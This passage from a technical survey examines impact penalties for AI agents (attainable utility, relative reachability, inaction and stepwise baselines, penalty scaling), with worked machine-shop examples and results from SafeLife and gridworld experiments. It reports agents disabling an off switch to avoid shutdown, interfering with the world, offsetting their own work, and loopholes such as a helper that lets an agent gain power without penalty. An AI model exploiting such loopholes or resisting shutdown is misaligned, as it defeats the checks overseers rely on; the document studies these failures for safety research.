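The shop agent makes the bracket at any $\lambda$. Suppose a designer wants an agent on the bare floor to make brackets too, and so sets $\lambda$ just below 0.5. At that setting, the shop agent's penalty for burning down the shop is about 0.4, less than half the reward for one bracket.

The first row also depends on how general the machine is. Suppose the agent builds a jig that makes only brackets, again in 20 steps, and one of ten auxiliary goals is to make another bracket. Only the agent's ability to achieve that goal changes, and the penalty is 0.079. If none of the ten goals involves brackets, the penalty is zero. This gives an agent on the bare floor a reason to build the narrowest tool that will do the job. Turner similarly expected that a self-improving agent would face a steep penalty for general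 improvements and make only the minimal ones its task requires. That seems like the right incentive, and it's probably the best argument for counting gains.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on the discount factor. *Conservative Agency* uses 0.996 by default and reports that lower values penalised ordinary movement, because attainable utility became too sensitive to whatever was nearby. At 0.996, a delay of twenty steps hardly matters to the agent, so building the machine raises the attainable utility for each goal only from 0.92 to 0.996, and the penalty for building it is 0.08 instead of 0.79.

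### Rebuilding and buying

A proposition in the appendix to the SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues makes the link between speed and penalty precise. Suppose the agent can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

$$\big|V_R(s) - V_R(s')\big| \le \frac{1 - \gamma^{\max(k_1, k_2)}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

These goals can give a reward of up to 1 at every step, so their largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The most that a change can alter a goal's value depends on how many steps it takes to make the change or to undo it, whichever is longer. Moving a crate one square changes no goal's value by more than 1 if the agent can return to the earlier state in one step. Building a machine can change a goal's value by up to 8.8 if it takes 20 steps to build and fewer to take apart.

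An agent that can rebuild quickly therefore incurs little penalty for destroying things. If the shop agent could put the machine back up in two steps, burning it down would lower each value in the bracket example from 0.9 to $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, for a penalty of 0.17 instead of 0.79. Naiff and Goel's objection to reachability, that power undermines a limit on losses, applies here too. Counting gains answers part of it, because an agent that *acquires* the ability to rebuild in two steps incurs a penalty when it does so. But an agent that starts with that ability never incurs this penalty, because the two-sided measure penalises only changes in power.

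The same thing happens with purchases. If the agent on the bare floor has an account with a supplier who sells the finished machine, and buying it takes one step, then every part is two steps away, one to buy the machine and one to use it. Each goal is therefore worth 0.81 before the purchase. Buying the machine raises this to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.09. The agent that builds an identical machine by hand incurs a penalty nearly nine times as large.

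The other 0.70 comes from the account, since it is the difference between 0.11 without the account and 0.81 with it. The agent incurs the 0.70 if it opens the account itself, but never does if the designers open the account before it starts. This is arguably correct, since the designers increased the agent's power. But it also means that the penalty for buying a machine may be small because the agent already had so much power, so a small penalty isn't evidence that the agent has little.

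### The off switch

The other reason for counting gains, and the one Turner and colleagues emphasise in *Conservative Agency*, is to penalise an agent for avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that somebody will switch it off if it does nothing. It can attain nothing once it is off, so every auxiliary goal has a baseline value of zero. If it hides in the factory instead, those values stay high. A measure that penalises only losses does not penalise hiding. A measure that penalises all changes does, because avoiding shutdown, like acquiring a very general tool, produces a large gain on almost every goal.

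The off-switch test in the previous section, known as Survival, supports this. With the initial inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents disabled the switch under the loss-only measures but not under the two-sided ones, although the agents that left it alone did not complete the task. With the stepwise baseline, Turner and colleagues likewise found that attainable utility passed the test and its loss-only variant failed.

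The two papers report conflicting results for the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' runs, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline, probably because disabling it is irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' runs, the agent using the starting-state version of attainable utility disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1. The implementations differ in several ways, and neither paper resolves the conflict.

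Even the two-sided penalty fails if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal's attainable value is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it waits one step, the value is still $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because an agent pursuing that goal could disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1. At a discount of 0.996, the full value of staying on is 250, so the penalty misses nearly all of it. For this reason, the simplest learned version of attainable utility failed the test.

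Turner and colleagues addressed this by extending both branches before comparing them. Their planning agents simulate taking the action and then doing nothing until step nine, when they compare what the agent could attain in each branch. An agent that left the switch alone is off by then, so the gap is large.

The remedy works because the world moves on while the agent waits. It wouldn't help with the machine from the supplier. After nine steps of doing nothing, the agent that didn't buy the machine can still buy it, so the penalty for buying remains 0.09. Only an offer that expires would behave like the off switch. (This comparison is a derivation.)

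The penalty also doesn't depend on why the agent is about to stop. If a faulty timer is going to cut the power, repairing it preserves the agent's abilities just as disabling the switch does, and incurs the same penalty. The agent would therefore let the fault stop it, though most owners would prefer that it fix the timer. Turner's 2018 version at least penalises the agent for switching itself off when nobody was going to, because doing so greatly reduces its ability to achieve nearly every goal.

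### The SafeLife experiments

The tests above used boards with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the SafeLife game, said that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took up this research in 2020.

In SafeLife, the agent sees the 25 by 25 cells around itself. It can move in four directions, create or destroy a living cell next to it, or do nothing. It is rewarded only for its task, which is either to build grey patterns in marked places or to remove red cells. The board also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have developed without the agent, and wrecking one pattern adds roughly 4.

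Random rewards over billions of states would be hopeless to learn, so Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goal in a different way. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, and that number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of it was attainable from different positions, then 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the penalty switched on, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. (The hardest task used a slightly different schedule.) They compared this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

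| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the initial board caused fewer side effects than attainable utility on two of the three static tasks, but it earned less reward. On the task with random new cells, it usually earned no reward, because the board there changes whatever the agent does.

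One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, although more goals had helped in the small puzzles. Turner and colleagues said this surprised them. When they raised $\lambda$ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. They also scored the agents on their training boards, and in a separate sweep, side effects tended to increase with the variety of boards.

The main limitation of the SafeLife experiments for studying infrastructure is that the agent has nothing to acquire. It has the same few actions throughout, and no tool on the board gives it more. The experiments are decent evidence that attainable utility discourages damage in a complicated world, but they barely test the claim that it discourages acquiring means. The auxiliary goal would be a weak point in such a test because it comes from random exploration. An agent moving at random is unlikely to build a machine that requires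 20 correct steps in a row to build, so the compressed number used as the auxiliary goal might not reflect machines at all.

### Later versions and the abilities they assume

Recent extensions have moved away from computing what the agent could attain. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scores from a panel of overseers, so a new tool adds to the penalty only if it changes at least one overseer's score.

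Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further in a similar direction. The aim is an agent that provably accepts correction and shutdown, even when it can't observe everything. It has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and, last, doing the task. The low-impact objective is the negative of

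$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b}\big[u_i(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b'}\big[u_i(S)\big] \Big|.$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief about the state of the world, and $b'$ is its belief after it acts and the human replies. Each $u_i$ is a feature of the state with a value between 0 and 1, such as whether the off switch works or the power supply is intact.

Nayebi presents this measure as an extension of attainable utility to agents with partial information, but it omits the maximum over policies. The formula evaluates each $u_i$ on the state itself, ignoring what the agent could do from there. In an example derived from the formula, if one of ten features is "there is a machine on the floor", building the machine incurs a penalty of 0.1. A jig with its own feature would incur the same penalty, although it makes only one kind of part. If the designer didn't include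 a feature for machines and no other feature changes, the penalty for building the machine is zero. In depending only on listed features of the state, the measure is closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts about the world than to attainable utility.

Nayebi's conditions on the weights also rule out the kind of trade-off that let Krakovna's agent break eggs for an omelette, because they make the smallest possible impact penalty outweigh any difference in task reward. So if a feature does record the machine, and the higher priorities let the agent choose between building it and leaving things alone, the agent will leave things alone however much the bracket is worth. In the shop, the same agent could keep making brackets as long as no feature tracks the steel.

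The theory takes the agent's starting abilities as an input. In the multi-step version, the designer supplies a finite set of actions for the application, which must include at least one admissible task action. One of the actions is launching a copy of the agent, which inherits the same five objectives. But no term measures how powerful the initial set is, so an agent with administrator rights over a company's servers and one that can only send messages both start from zero. Nayebi describes impact signals of this kind as workable for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), but lists agents that use tools for hours at a time as an open problem.

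## The unit in which impact is measured

The bare agent's penalty of 0.79 for building its machine means little on its own. If the designer set the reward for each auxiliary goal to 100 instead of 1, the best plan for every goal would stay the same, but the penalty would be 79. Adding a constant to a reward function also leaves the goal unchanged. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives this as the reason for dividing the penalty by some other quantity.

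The scale of the task reward is just as arbitrary. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues prove that designers who multiply the task reward by some number must multiply the weight $\lambda$ by the same number to get the same behaviour. A weight of 0.5 could therefore be strict or lax, depending on the scale of the reward. The default weight in the small puzzles was 0.67, while the weight in SafeLife started lower and rose to 0.1. But the SafeLife penalty had no denominator, and Turner and colleagues note that its auxiliary rewards weren't comparable even between trials. We therefore can't tell from the two weights which agent was penalised more heavily.

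### Dividing by what the agent could attain anyway

With the denominator from *Conservative Agency*, the total attainable after a no-op, the agent's reward is

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent can attain for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

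This gives $\lambda$ a rough meaning. If an action removes all the agent's abilities, the numerator equals the denominator and the penalty is exactly $\lambda$. In most of the small puzzles, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could attain nothing, so the reward minus the penalty was $1 - \lambda$. Turner and colleagues report that the agent never finished this way when $\lambda$ was above 1, even though the puzzles differed and the auxiliary goals were random.

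The trouble starts when two agents have different equipment. In the machine example, each auxiliary goal was worth 0.109 to the bare agent and 0.9 to the shop agent. Suppose each agent makes an improvement that raises these values by 0.05 on average. The penalty, before weighting, is $0.05/0.109 \approx 0.46$ for the bare agent and $0.05/0.9 \approx 0.06$ for the shop agent. The same absolute gain counts eight times as much on the bare floor. (These figures, and the others below for the two agents, are derived from the published formulas.)

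This denominator makes some sense because a step saved counts as the same amount of impact everywhere. At a discount of 0.9, bringing a goal one step closer raises its value by a ninth, whether the goal was 21 steps away or two. But the denominator also makes gains and losses lopsided. No loss can count for more than 1, while building the machine in one go counts for 7.2. The shop agent's largest possible gain counts for only 0.11.

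Turner himself objected in 2020 that this denominator shrinks the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful. He thought that going from 0.5 to 0.9 of the highest attainable value involved far less power than going from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent might manage the first step by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but the second probably means taking power away from people. Yet the formula gives the first step a penalty of 0.8 and the second a penalty of only 0.1.

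The denominator doesn't fully solve the original problem either. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 to every auxiliary reward at every step, whatever the agent does. This leaves the goals unchanged but, at a discount of 0.9, adds 1 to every attainable value. The machine still raises each value by 0.79, but the denominator goes from 0.109 to 1.109, so the penalty for building it falls from 7.2 to 0.71. Turner and colleagues prove that the added constant has no effect if the denominator is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action.

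### One paperclip

*Towards a New Impact Measure* had already proposed such an action. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent signals it. The unit is the penalty for sending that signal, and the agent recalculates it at every step. The agent's total penalty is its impact divided by $N$ units, where $N$ is a budget counted in paperclips. Since the task is worth at most 1, the agent never takes an action whose impact exceeds the budget.

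In one of Turner's examples, an agent has the task of painting a square and can also enter a closet through a one-way door. It has four equally weighted auxiliary goals: to have the square painted, to have it unpainted, to be in the closet and to be outside it. Tipping over the paint rules out one goal, for a raw penalty of 1/4. With a unit of 0.5 and a budget of one unit, the scaled penalty is 1/2, so painting still gains the agent 1/2. Entering the closet before painting rules out two goals, which uses up the whole budget and gains the agent nothing.

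An agent could cheat by making paperclips more disruptive, which would enlarge the unit, so Turner gave a penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expects to have this effect. As further protection, the designers can use the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions and keep the smallest non-zero value the agent has ever calculated. The unit doesn't have to equal one paperclip's impact exactly, as long as it is no larger.

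How the unit varies with equipment depends on what the agent gives up to make a paperclip. Suppose making one delays every other goal by a hundredth of a step. The unit is then about 0.00012 for the bare agent and 0.00095 for the shop agent, the same factor of eight as before, because an agent that can attain more loses more from a delay. If making the paperclip instead uses up a little steel, the unit shrinks as the agent's stock grows, because the loss makes less difference when the stock is large.

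Keeping the smallest value helps in the case of the delay. An agent that starts on the bare floor and builds its own shop keeps using 0.00012, so its growing power doesn't loosen the penalty. But for an agent that starts in the shop, the smallest value it has calculated is 0.00095. Two agents with identical shops and programs could therefore have budgets that differ by a factor of eight because only one of them built its shop.

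Turner kept the smallest value so that the unit would track current circumstances, but this means the unit can only shrink. If a large delivery of steel makes producing a paperclip trivial for a day, the unit stays small after the steel is gone, and ordinary work may then count as too much impact. This is at least safer than a unit that is too large.

In one of Turner's thought experiments, the agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. It can now undo anything, so making a paperclip changes none of its abilities and the unit is zero. In that case, a special rule gives every action except the no-op a penalty of 1.01. The task's reward can't exceed 1, so the agent does nothing. Turner called this result trivial, and it depends entirely on the special rule. The raw penalty for remaking the Earth would also be zero, because the agent could undo that too.

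As a side effect, the rule stops any agent that is certain that, whatever it does, somebody will switch it off before its planning period ends. Turner suggested a period of 100 years, so a robot with a fixed retirement date within that time might never start work.

Because the unit is recalculated, Turner also expected the agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware to keep about the same budget, though it could use that budget more efficiently to make more paperclips. The budget is meant to limit disturbance, and better equipment produces more output for the same disturbance. That seems right for a machine shop, where extra brackets are harmless. It is less reassuring if the output itself is dangerous, since $N$ puts no fixed limit on how much of it the agent makes.

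The unit can also be too small to be useful. Suppose people are used to the paperclip device, but anything else the agent does makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Even a slight change in that chance affects nearly every auxiliary goal. The unit doesn't include this effect, so every other action could exceed the budget.

### The cost of a wasted step

In 2020 Turner proposed dividing by what the agent loses if it does nothing for one step. The new formula also drops the auxiliary goals and looks only at the agent's ability to do its own task. The penalty is

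$$\lambda\, \frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s'')],\; 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$V_R(s)$ is the most task reward the agent can attain from its current state $s$. The state $s'$ follows the action under consideration, and $s''$ follows a no-op. The numerator is how much more task reward the agent can attain from $s'$ than from $s''$, or zero if it can attain less. It excludes the reward the action earns immediately, so the agent can collect that reward without penalty. In the denominator, $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ is the most the agent can attain if it begins with a no-op, so the difference is the reward lost by wasting a step. If that loss is zero, doing nothing is already an optimal choice, and the agent does nothing.

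Turner gave up separate auxiliary goals because a clever enough agent might gain power without affecting its ability to achieve them. For example, it could build a machine that holds it back whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal. This trick is harder when the penalty is based on the agent's own task, because the agent seeks power in order to do that task. Turner also stopped counting losses, because cautious behaviour often means passing up task reward. The resulting measure penalises only gains in power, so it doesn't protect a vase, and the shop agent could burn down the shop without penalty.

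Turner tried the formula on the off-switch puzzle from *Conservative Agency*, in which the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. With the simplest learned version of attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less, but with the new formula it did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less.

The two weights aren't in the same unit, so comparing them doesn't show an eightfold improvement. Under the old formula, the only substantial penalty came from ending the episode, which is why the threshold was 1. The new formula instead penalizes each step on the best route by $\lambda/\gamma$, unless the step earns an immediate reward. At a discount of 0.996, that penalty is almost exactly $\lambda$. If a route has eight such steps and a reward of 1 at the end, the agent gives up once $\lambda$ is much above 1/8. The result would fit a route of about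 that length. But the agent would also refuse a harmless eight-step walk at the same weight, so the puzzle doesn't show that the formula separates disabling a switch from ordinary work. Turner left open whether the formula would lead to mild behaviour in richer environments.

The new denominator was meant to stop the penalty from shrinking as the agent grows more powerful, and it does so for the best available step. But the denominator still grows with the agent's equipment. At a discount factor of 0.9, a wasted step loses a tenth of the value the agent could attain. That loss is 0.011 on the bare floor and 0.09 in the shop.

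Stuart Armstrong found a way to keep the numerator at zero. The agent builds a helper that holds the agent back for a turn if the helper is finished on time, but starts work at once if it is finished a turn late. The agent then loses nothing by pausing, so continuing to build brings no gain over a no-op. The agent could acquire very powerful infrastructure this way with almost no penalty. Turner broadly accepted the objection.

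### Lowering the weight until the agent works

Whatever the unit, the designer still has to choose a weight. The obvious method is to start with a very heavy one and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues found some support for this in the crate puzzle, where side effects appeared only at small weights. A designer using this method would have found good behaviour before the side effects appeared.

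Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a safe range exists, partly because news of the AI doing anything at all could spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI, so any useful act would have a large impact. Naiff and Goel add that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers can't, so the designers could misjudge which range is safe even if the penalty is correct.

Turner worked out in 2020 how far apart useful and catastrophic plans have to be for this method to work. Suppose the task reward lies between 0 and 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any acceptable plan worth considering, and the best and worst acceptable plans differ by at least 0.3 in reward. Then the weight at which the agent first picks an acceptable plan is at least $10 \times 0.3 = 3$ times the weight at which it could pick a catastrophic one. A designer who lowers the weight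 gradually can therefore stop well before a catastrophic plan becomes possible. The margin is a ratio, so the starting weight must also be high enough to rule out catastrophic plans. Turner suggested starting with an allowance equal to the impact of one paperclip.

The margin depends heavily on equipment. In the shop, with plenty of steel, making a bracket has no impact, so the agent does it at any penalty weight. On the bare floor, the agent must first build the machine. If impact is measured as the overall change in attainable utility, that plan scores 0.79, and no plan can score more than 0.89. No plan's impact can therefore be more than 1.13 times as large, so Turner's result can guarantee a margin of at most 13%. Changing the denominator doesn't raise this limit if both impacts are still divided by the same number.

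An agent that is heavily penalized from the start of training may settle on doing nothing before it has learned the task, so Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's weight during training in SafeLife. Starting with a heavy penalty is safer for an agent that already knows how to do its job.

### Moving a tuned agent, or handing it a new tool

A penalty weight that designers choose in the shop may be useless on the bare floor. The shop agent makes brackets even under the heaviest weight they try, so they have no reason to lower it. On the bare floor, the same weight keeps the agent idle, which is annoying but safe.

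The opposite change, lowering the weight until the bare agent builds its machine, is more dangerous. The table below lists the threshold weights for a bracket with a reward of 1, calculated by adding up the discounted penalties for the 20 building steps. The last column shows the shop agent's penalty for burning down the shop at each weight.

| Penalty divided by | Bare agent builds only if $\lambda$ is below | Shop agent's penalty for arson |
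|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| What the agent could attain after a no-op | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| The cost of a wasted step, counting only gains for the task | 0.012 | 0 |

Both of Turner's denominators make the transfer worse. The bare agent has little ability, so dividing by that ability makes each building step look large, and the designers have to lower the penalty weight further to get any work done. When the same weight is then used in the shop, it hardly restrains the agent.

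Experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether the same weight works in more than one setting. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test this, because they chose a separate weight for every penalty in every world. The planning agent in *Conservative Agency* got the best outcome in all five puzzles with a weight of 0.67, which is decent evidence that dividing by attainable utility helps across different layouts. But the agent had the same five actions in every puzzle.

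In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on one pattern-building task and then used them on all four tasks. The penalty reduced side effects most on the tuning task and least on the task of removing red cells. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the weight alone, but because the penalty had no denominator and each run used a new random auxiliary goal, a weight of 0.1 may have been much stricter in some runs than in others.

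New tools can have the same effect as a move. Suppose somebody delivers the finished machine to the bare agent after the designers have set the penalty weight $\lambda$. The agent incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, because it did nothing to get the machine. If the penalty is divided by attainable utility, the denominator rises from 0.109 to 0.9, and a later change of the same size counts for about an eighth as much. The delivery therefore affects those penalties as much as cutting $\lambda$ by a factor of eight would. The paperclip unit does better if making a paperclip delays the agent by a fixed amount, because the unit stays as small as it was before the delivery.

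The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps adjusting the weight, so it could eventually respond to a new tool, but that may not help if the first misuse is a disaster. A simpler precaution is to return to a very heavy weight and restart the search whenever the agent gets a new tool. The designers would lose nothing by doing this, because with the machine in place and plenty of steel, the agent can make brackets at any setting of the weight.

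## Which equipment the baseline takes as given

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent on the bare floor incurs no penalty when somebody delivers a finished machine. Under the starting-state baseline, the same delivery is a huge change. The floor was empty when the designers switched the agent on, and now each auxiliary goal is worth 0.9 instead of 0.109. If we divide the change by the value in the baseline state, the penalty is 7.2 at every step from then on, although the agent hasn't moved. The initial inaction baseline gives zero again, since the delivery didn't depend on the agent. (These figures, and the others below for brackets, steel and machines, are derived from the published formulas.)

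Turner and colleagues describe the choice of baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. With the starting-state baseline, the designer assumes that somebody had already arranged the world well when the agent arrived. With the initial inaction baseline, the designer assumes that processes already under way will keep it that way. With the stepwise baseline, the designer assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

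### The stock on the first day

The starting-state baseline is the state of the economy on the day the agent is deployed. If the shop had one bandsaw and eleven bars of steel that morning, any other number counts as a deviation, whoever caused it. An agent can therefore lower its penalty by preventing other people from changing things. Researchers call this behavior *interference*.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it moves the dish off the belt. A score of 1 means the agent left the sushi alone, and 0 means it took it. An agent with no penalty had no reason to prefer either route and scored 0.8, mostly leaving the sushi alone. The agent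 scored 0 when its penalty used the starting-state baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent avoided the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

So in this world, the penalty was worse than no penalty. Unreachability did no harm, but only because it is at its maximum whatever the agent does, as in the Box world. Turner and colleagues found the same fault in a world where a pallet is moving toward a person. Their agent with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to block the pallet.

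In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define interference formally. Remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward for avoiding side effects. If any policy now earns more than the default one, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Their smallest example has two states and a one-way step between them. Suppose another workshop is about to collect the last bar of steel from the rack, for good, and the agent could hide it. Let $F_0$ be the probability that a later task needs the bar in the rack, and $F_1$ the probability that it needs the rack empty. Without a baseline, the agent hides the bar whenever

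$$F_0 > (1 - \gamma)\, F_1.$$

At a discount of 0.9, the agent leaves the bar alone only if later tasks are at least ten times as likely to need an empty rack. When Krakovna and colleagues ran this kind of agent in Sushi, it interfered once per episode. It stopped interfering when they added a baseline of doing nothing from the start. With a neural network approximating the reward, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

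In a machine shop, the same incentive would push the agent to interfere with ordinary business. It would benefit from keeping colleagues away from the steel and stopping anyone from scrapping the old bandsaw. If the measure also counts gains, the agent would even benefit from turning away a new drill press. Naiff and Goel set this baseline aside because they doubt that anyone wants so much stagnation.

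### The economy without the agent

The initial inaction baseline includes whatever would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, so the agent incurs no penalty when deliveries arrive or customers eat their sushi. Every penalty with this baseline scored close to 1 in the Sushi environment.

The baseline can include a lot of other people's work. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses what would happen if nobody deployed the agent as its baseline. Its main example is a player who has spent a long time building a city in Minecraft and would carry on building without the AI. It also includes a small grid example in which human activity tends to move the world towards what the designer wants. The baseline in that example is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state on the first day and 3.7 from later improvements. The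 settings are arbitrary, but the example shows how much a comparison with the first day can leave out.

Marklund and colleagues use the baseline to separate helpful agents from harmful ones. They value outcomes by the designer's preferences, so an agent that improves on the baseline is helpful. An impact penalty is calculated without those preferences, so a two-sided measure counts the improvement as a deviation.

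"Without the agent" can also mean two things. Armstrong and Levinstein mean a world in which the agent never turned on. They give that world a real probability by sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Later papers mostly use a baseline in which the agent exists but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that these differ, since an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. The difference could be large in a workshop. If nobody had installed the agent, the owner might have hired a machinist and bought a full set of tools, but an owner with an idle agent may wait months before doing either. So the equipment that counts as normal depends on which definition the designer picked.

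The main flaw of this baseline appears in the Vase world, where a vase travels along a belt and breaks at the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the initial inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. Undoing one's own work to get closer to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

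| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | Good |
| Initial inaction | Close to 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Close to 1 | Good |

The scores in the table are for discounted relative reachability. Without discounting, the loss-only version didn't offset. The agent could still put the vase back at any time, so it had lost no options and incurred no penalty that offsetting could remove. Every two-sided version offset. Loss-only attainable utility sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to a learning process that hadn't settled.

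On the bare floor, with no deliveries and nobody else around, the starting-state and initial inaction baselines are the same. While the agent builds its machine, the penalty rises from 0.11 after the first step to 7.2 after the twentieth, and it stays there as long as the machine stands. If the agent keeps the machine for good, the penalties add up to 22.2 at a discount of 0.9. The bracket is worth 0.12 when the agent starts, so the agent builds the machine only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.0055. With the stepwise baseline, the limit was 0.12. If the agent can take the machine apart after finishing the bracket, it has good reason to do so. Turner and colleagues give the similar example of a factory robot that builds a car and immediately disassembles it.

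Naiff and Goel think the harm from offsetting depends on how much time has passed. Closing a door on the way out is sensible, but undoing something from long ago can hurt people who have since made plans around it, such as neighbours who have relied on the machine for a year. They suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares its whole plan with doing nothing over that period. The agent could still offset within the period, and the penalty would miss effects that arrive after it. A machine from an earlier period would be part of the baseline.

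### What the agent has already built

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to stop offsetting. It counts each change once, when the agent makes it, and then treats the result as part of the baseline for later steps. Every penalty with this baseline did well in both the Sushi and Vase environments.

For the agent on the bare floor, each building step raises the value of every auxiliary goal by a ninth. Each step's penalty relative to pausing is therefore 0.11, and the penalties for all 20 steps add up to 2.2. But comparing the finished machine directly with the bare floor gives a penalty of 7.2.

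The division causes this difference, since without it the instalments add up to 0.79, the same as the single comparison. Dividing measures each step against a floor that already includes the changes from earlier steps, much as interest compounds. Growth of about 11% per step multiplies a value by 8.2 over 20 steps, a rise of more than 700%, but the 20 percentages add up to only 222%.

Gradual growth therefore gets a low impact score under this baseline. Building the machine in two equal stages would score 3.7, and no number of stages brings the total below 2.1. The reduction is much bigger for larger projects. An agent that made itself a hundred times more able in one jump would score 99, but one that did so in many small steps would score about 4.6. Losses score higher when they are gradual. Wrecking the machine in one step scores 0.88, whereas taking it apart carefully over 20 steps scores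 2.0. It's hard to see why anyone would want gradual growth to score lower or careful dismantling to score higher.

Under the stepwise baseline, the machine becomes part of the baseline once the agent has built it. Dismantling it then adds to the penalty, whereas under the initial inaction baseline dismantling it would reduce the penalty. The stepwise baseline therefore discourages the agent from removing anything it has built, including things nobody asked for. This suits an owner who is glad to have the machine, but one who wanted only one bracket and an empty floor would be better off with the initial inaction baseline.

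### Effects that arrive later

The simplest stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulated period of doing nothing, which Turner and colleagues used for the off switch. They compare the two branches only once, at step nine. Suppose the agent buys steel on credit, and the supplier will close the account if the bill is unpaid at step twelve. A comparison at step nine would miss the problem because the agent could still pay then.

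Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole rollout. For a source of value $x$, such as the reachability of a particular state, the rollout value is

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(s_{t+k}),$$

where $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops. Say the agent puts a vase on a belt, and it breaks two steps later. With undiscounted reachability, the value of having a whole vase is 1 for two steps and 0 after that. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the rollout value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$, compared with 1 had the agent left the vase alone. The loss is 0.81, whereas without rollouts it would be 0. In general, a total loss that arrives $k$ steps later counts as $\gamma^k$.

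Rollouts also distort the penalty, because the simulated agent can't finish what it started. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but can't prepare to land. On the bare floor, an agent that lifts a heavy beam into place would be penalized for leaving it hanging, even if its next action would be to bolt it down. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

A deeper problem is that a rollout penalises a delayed effect without giving the agent a reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in the 2020 paper with an agent that has to go to the store. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the default outcome is an open door and a broken vase. Closing the door won't remove the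 penalty, so the agent walks off. The initial inaction baseline compares each later state with one in which the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious version. An agent accelerates towards its destination and by default would run a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. It already received the penalty for that collision when it accelerated. Braking would probably add another penalty, so the agent drives on.

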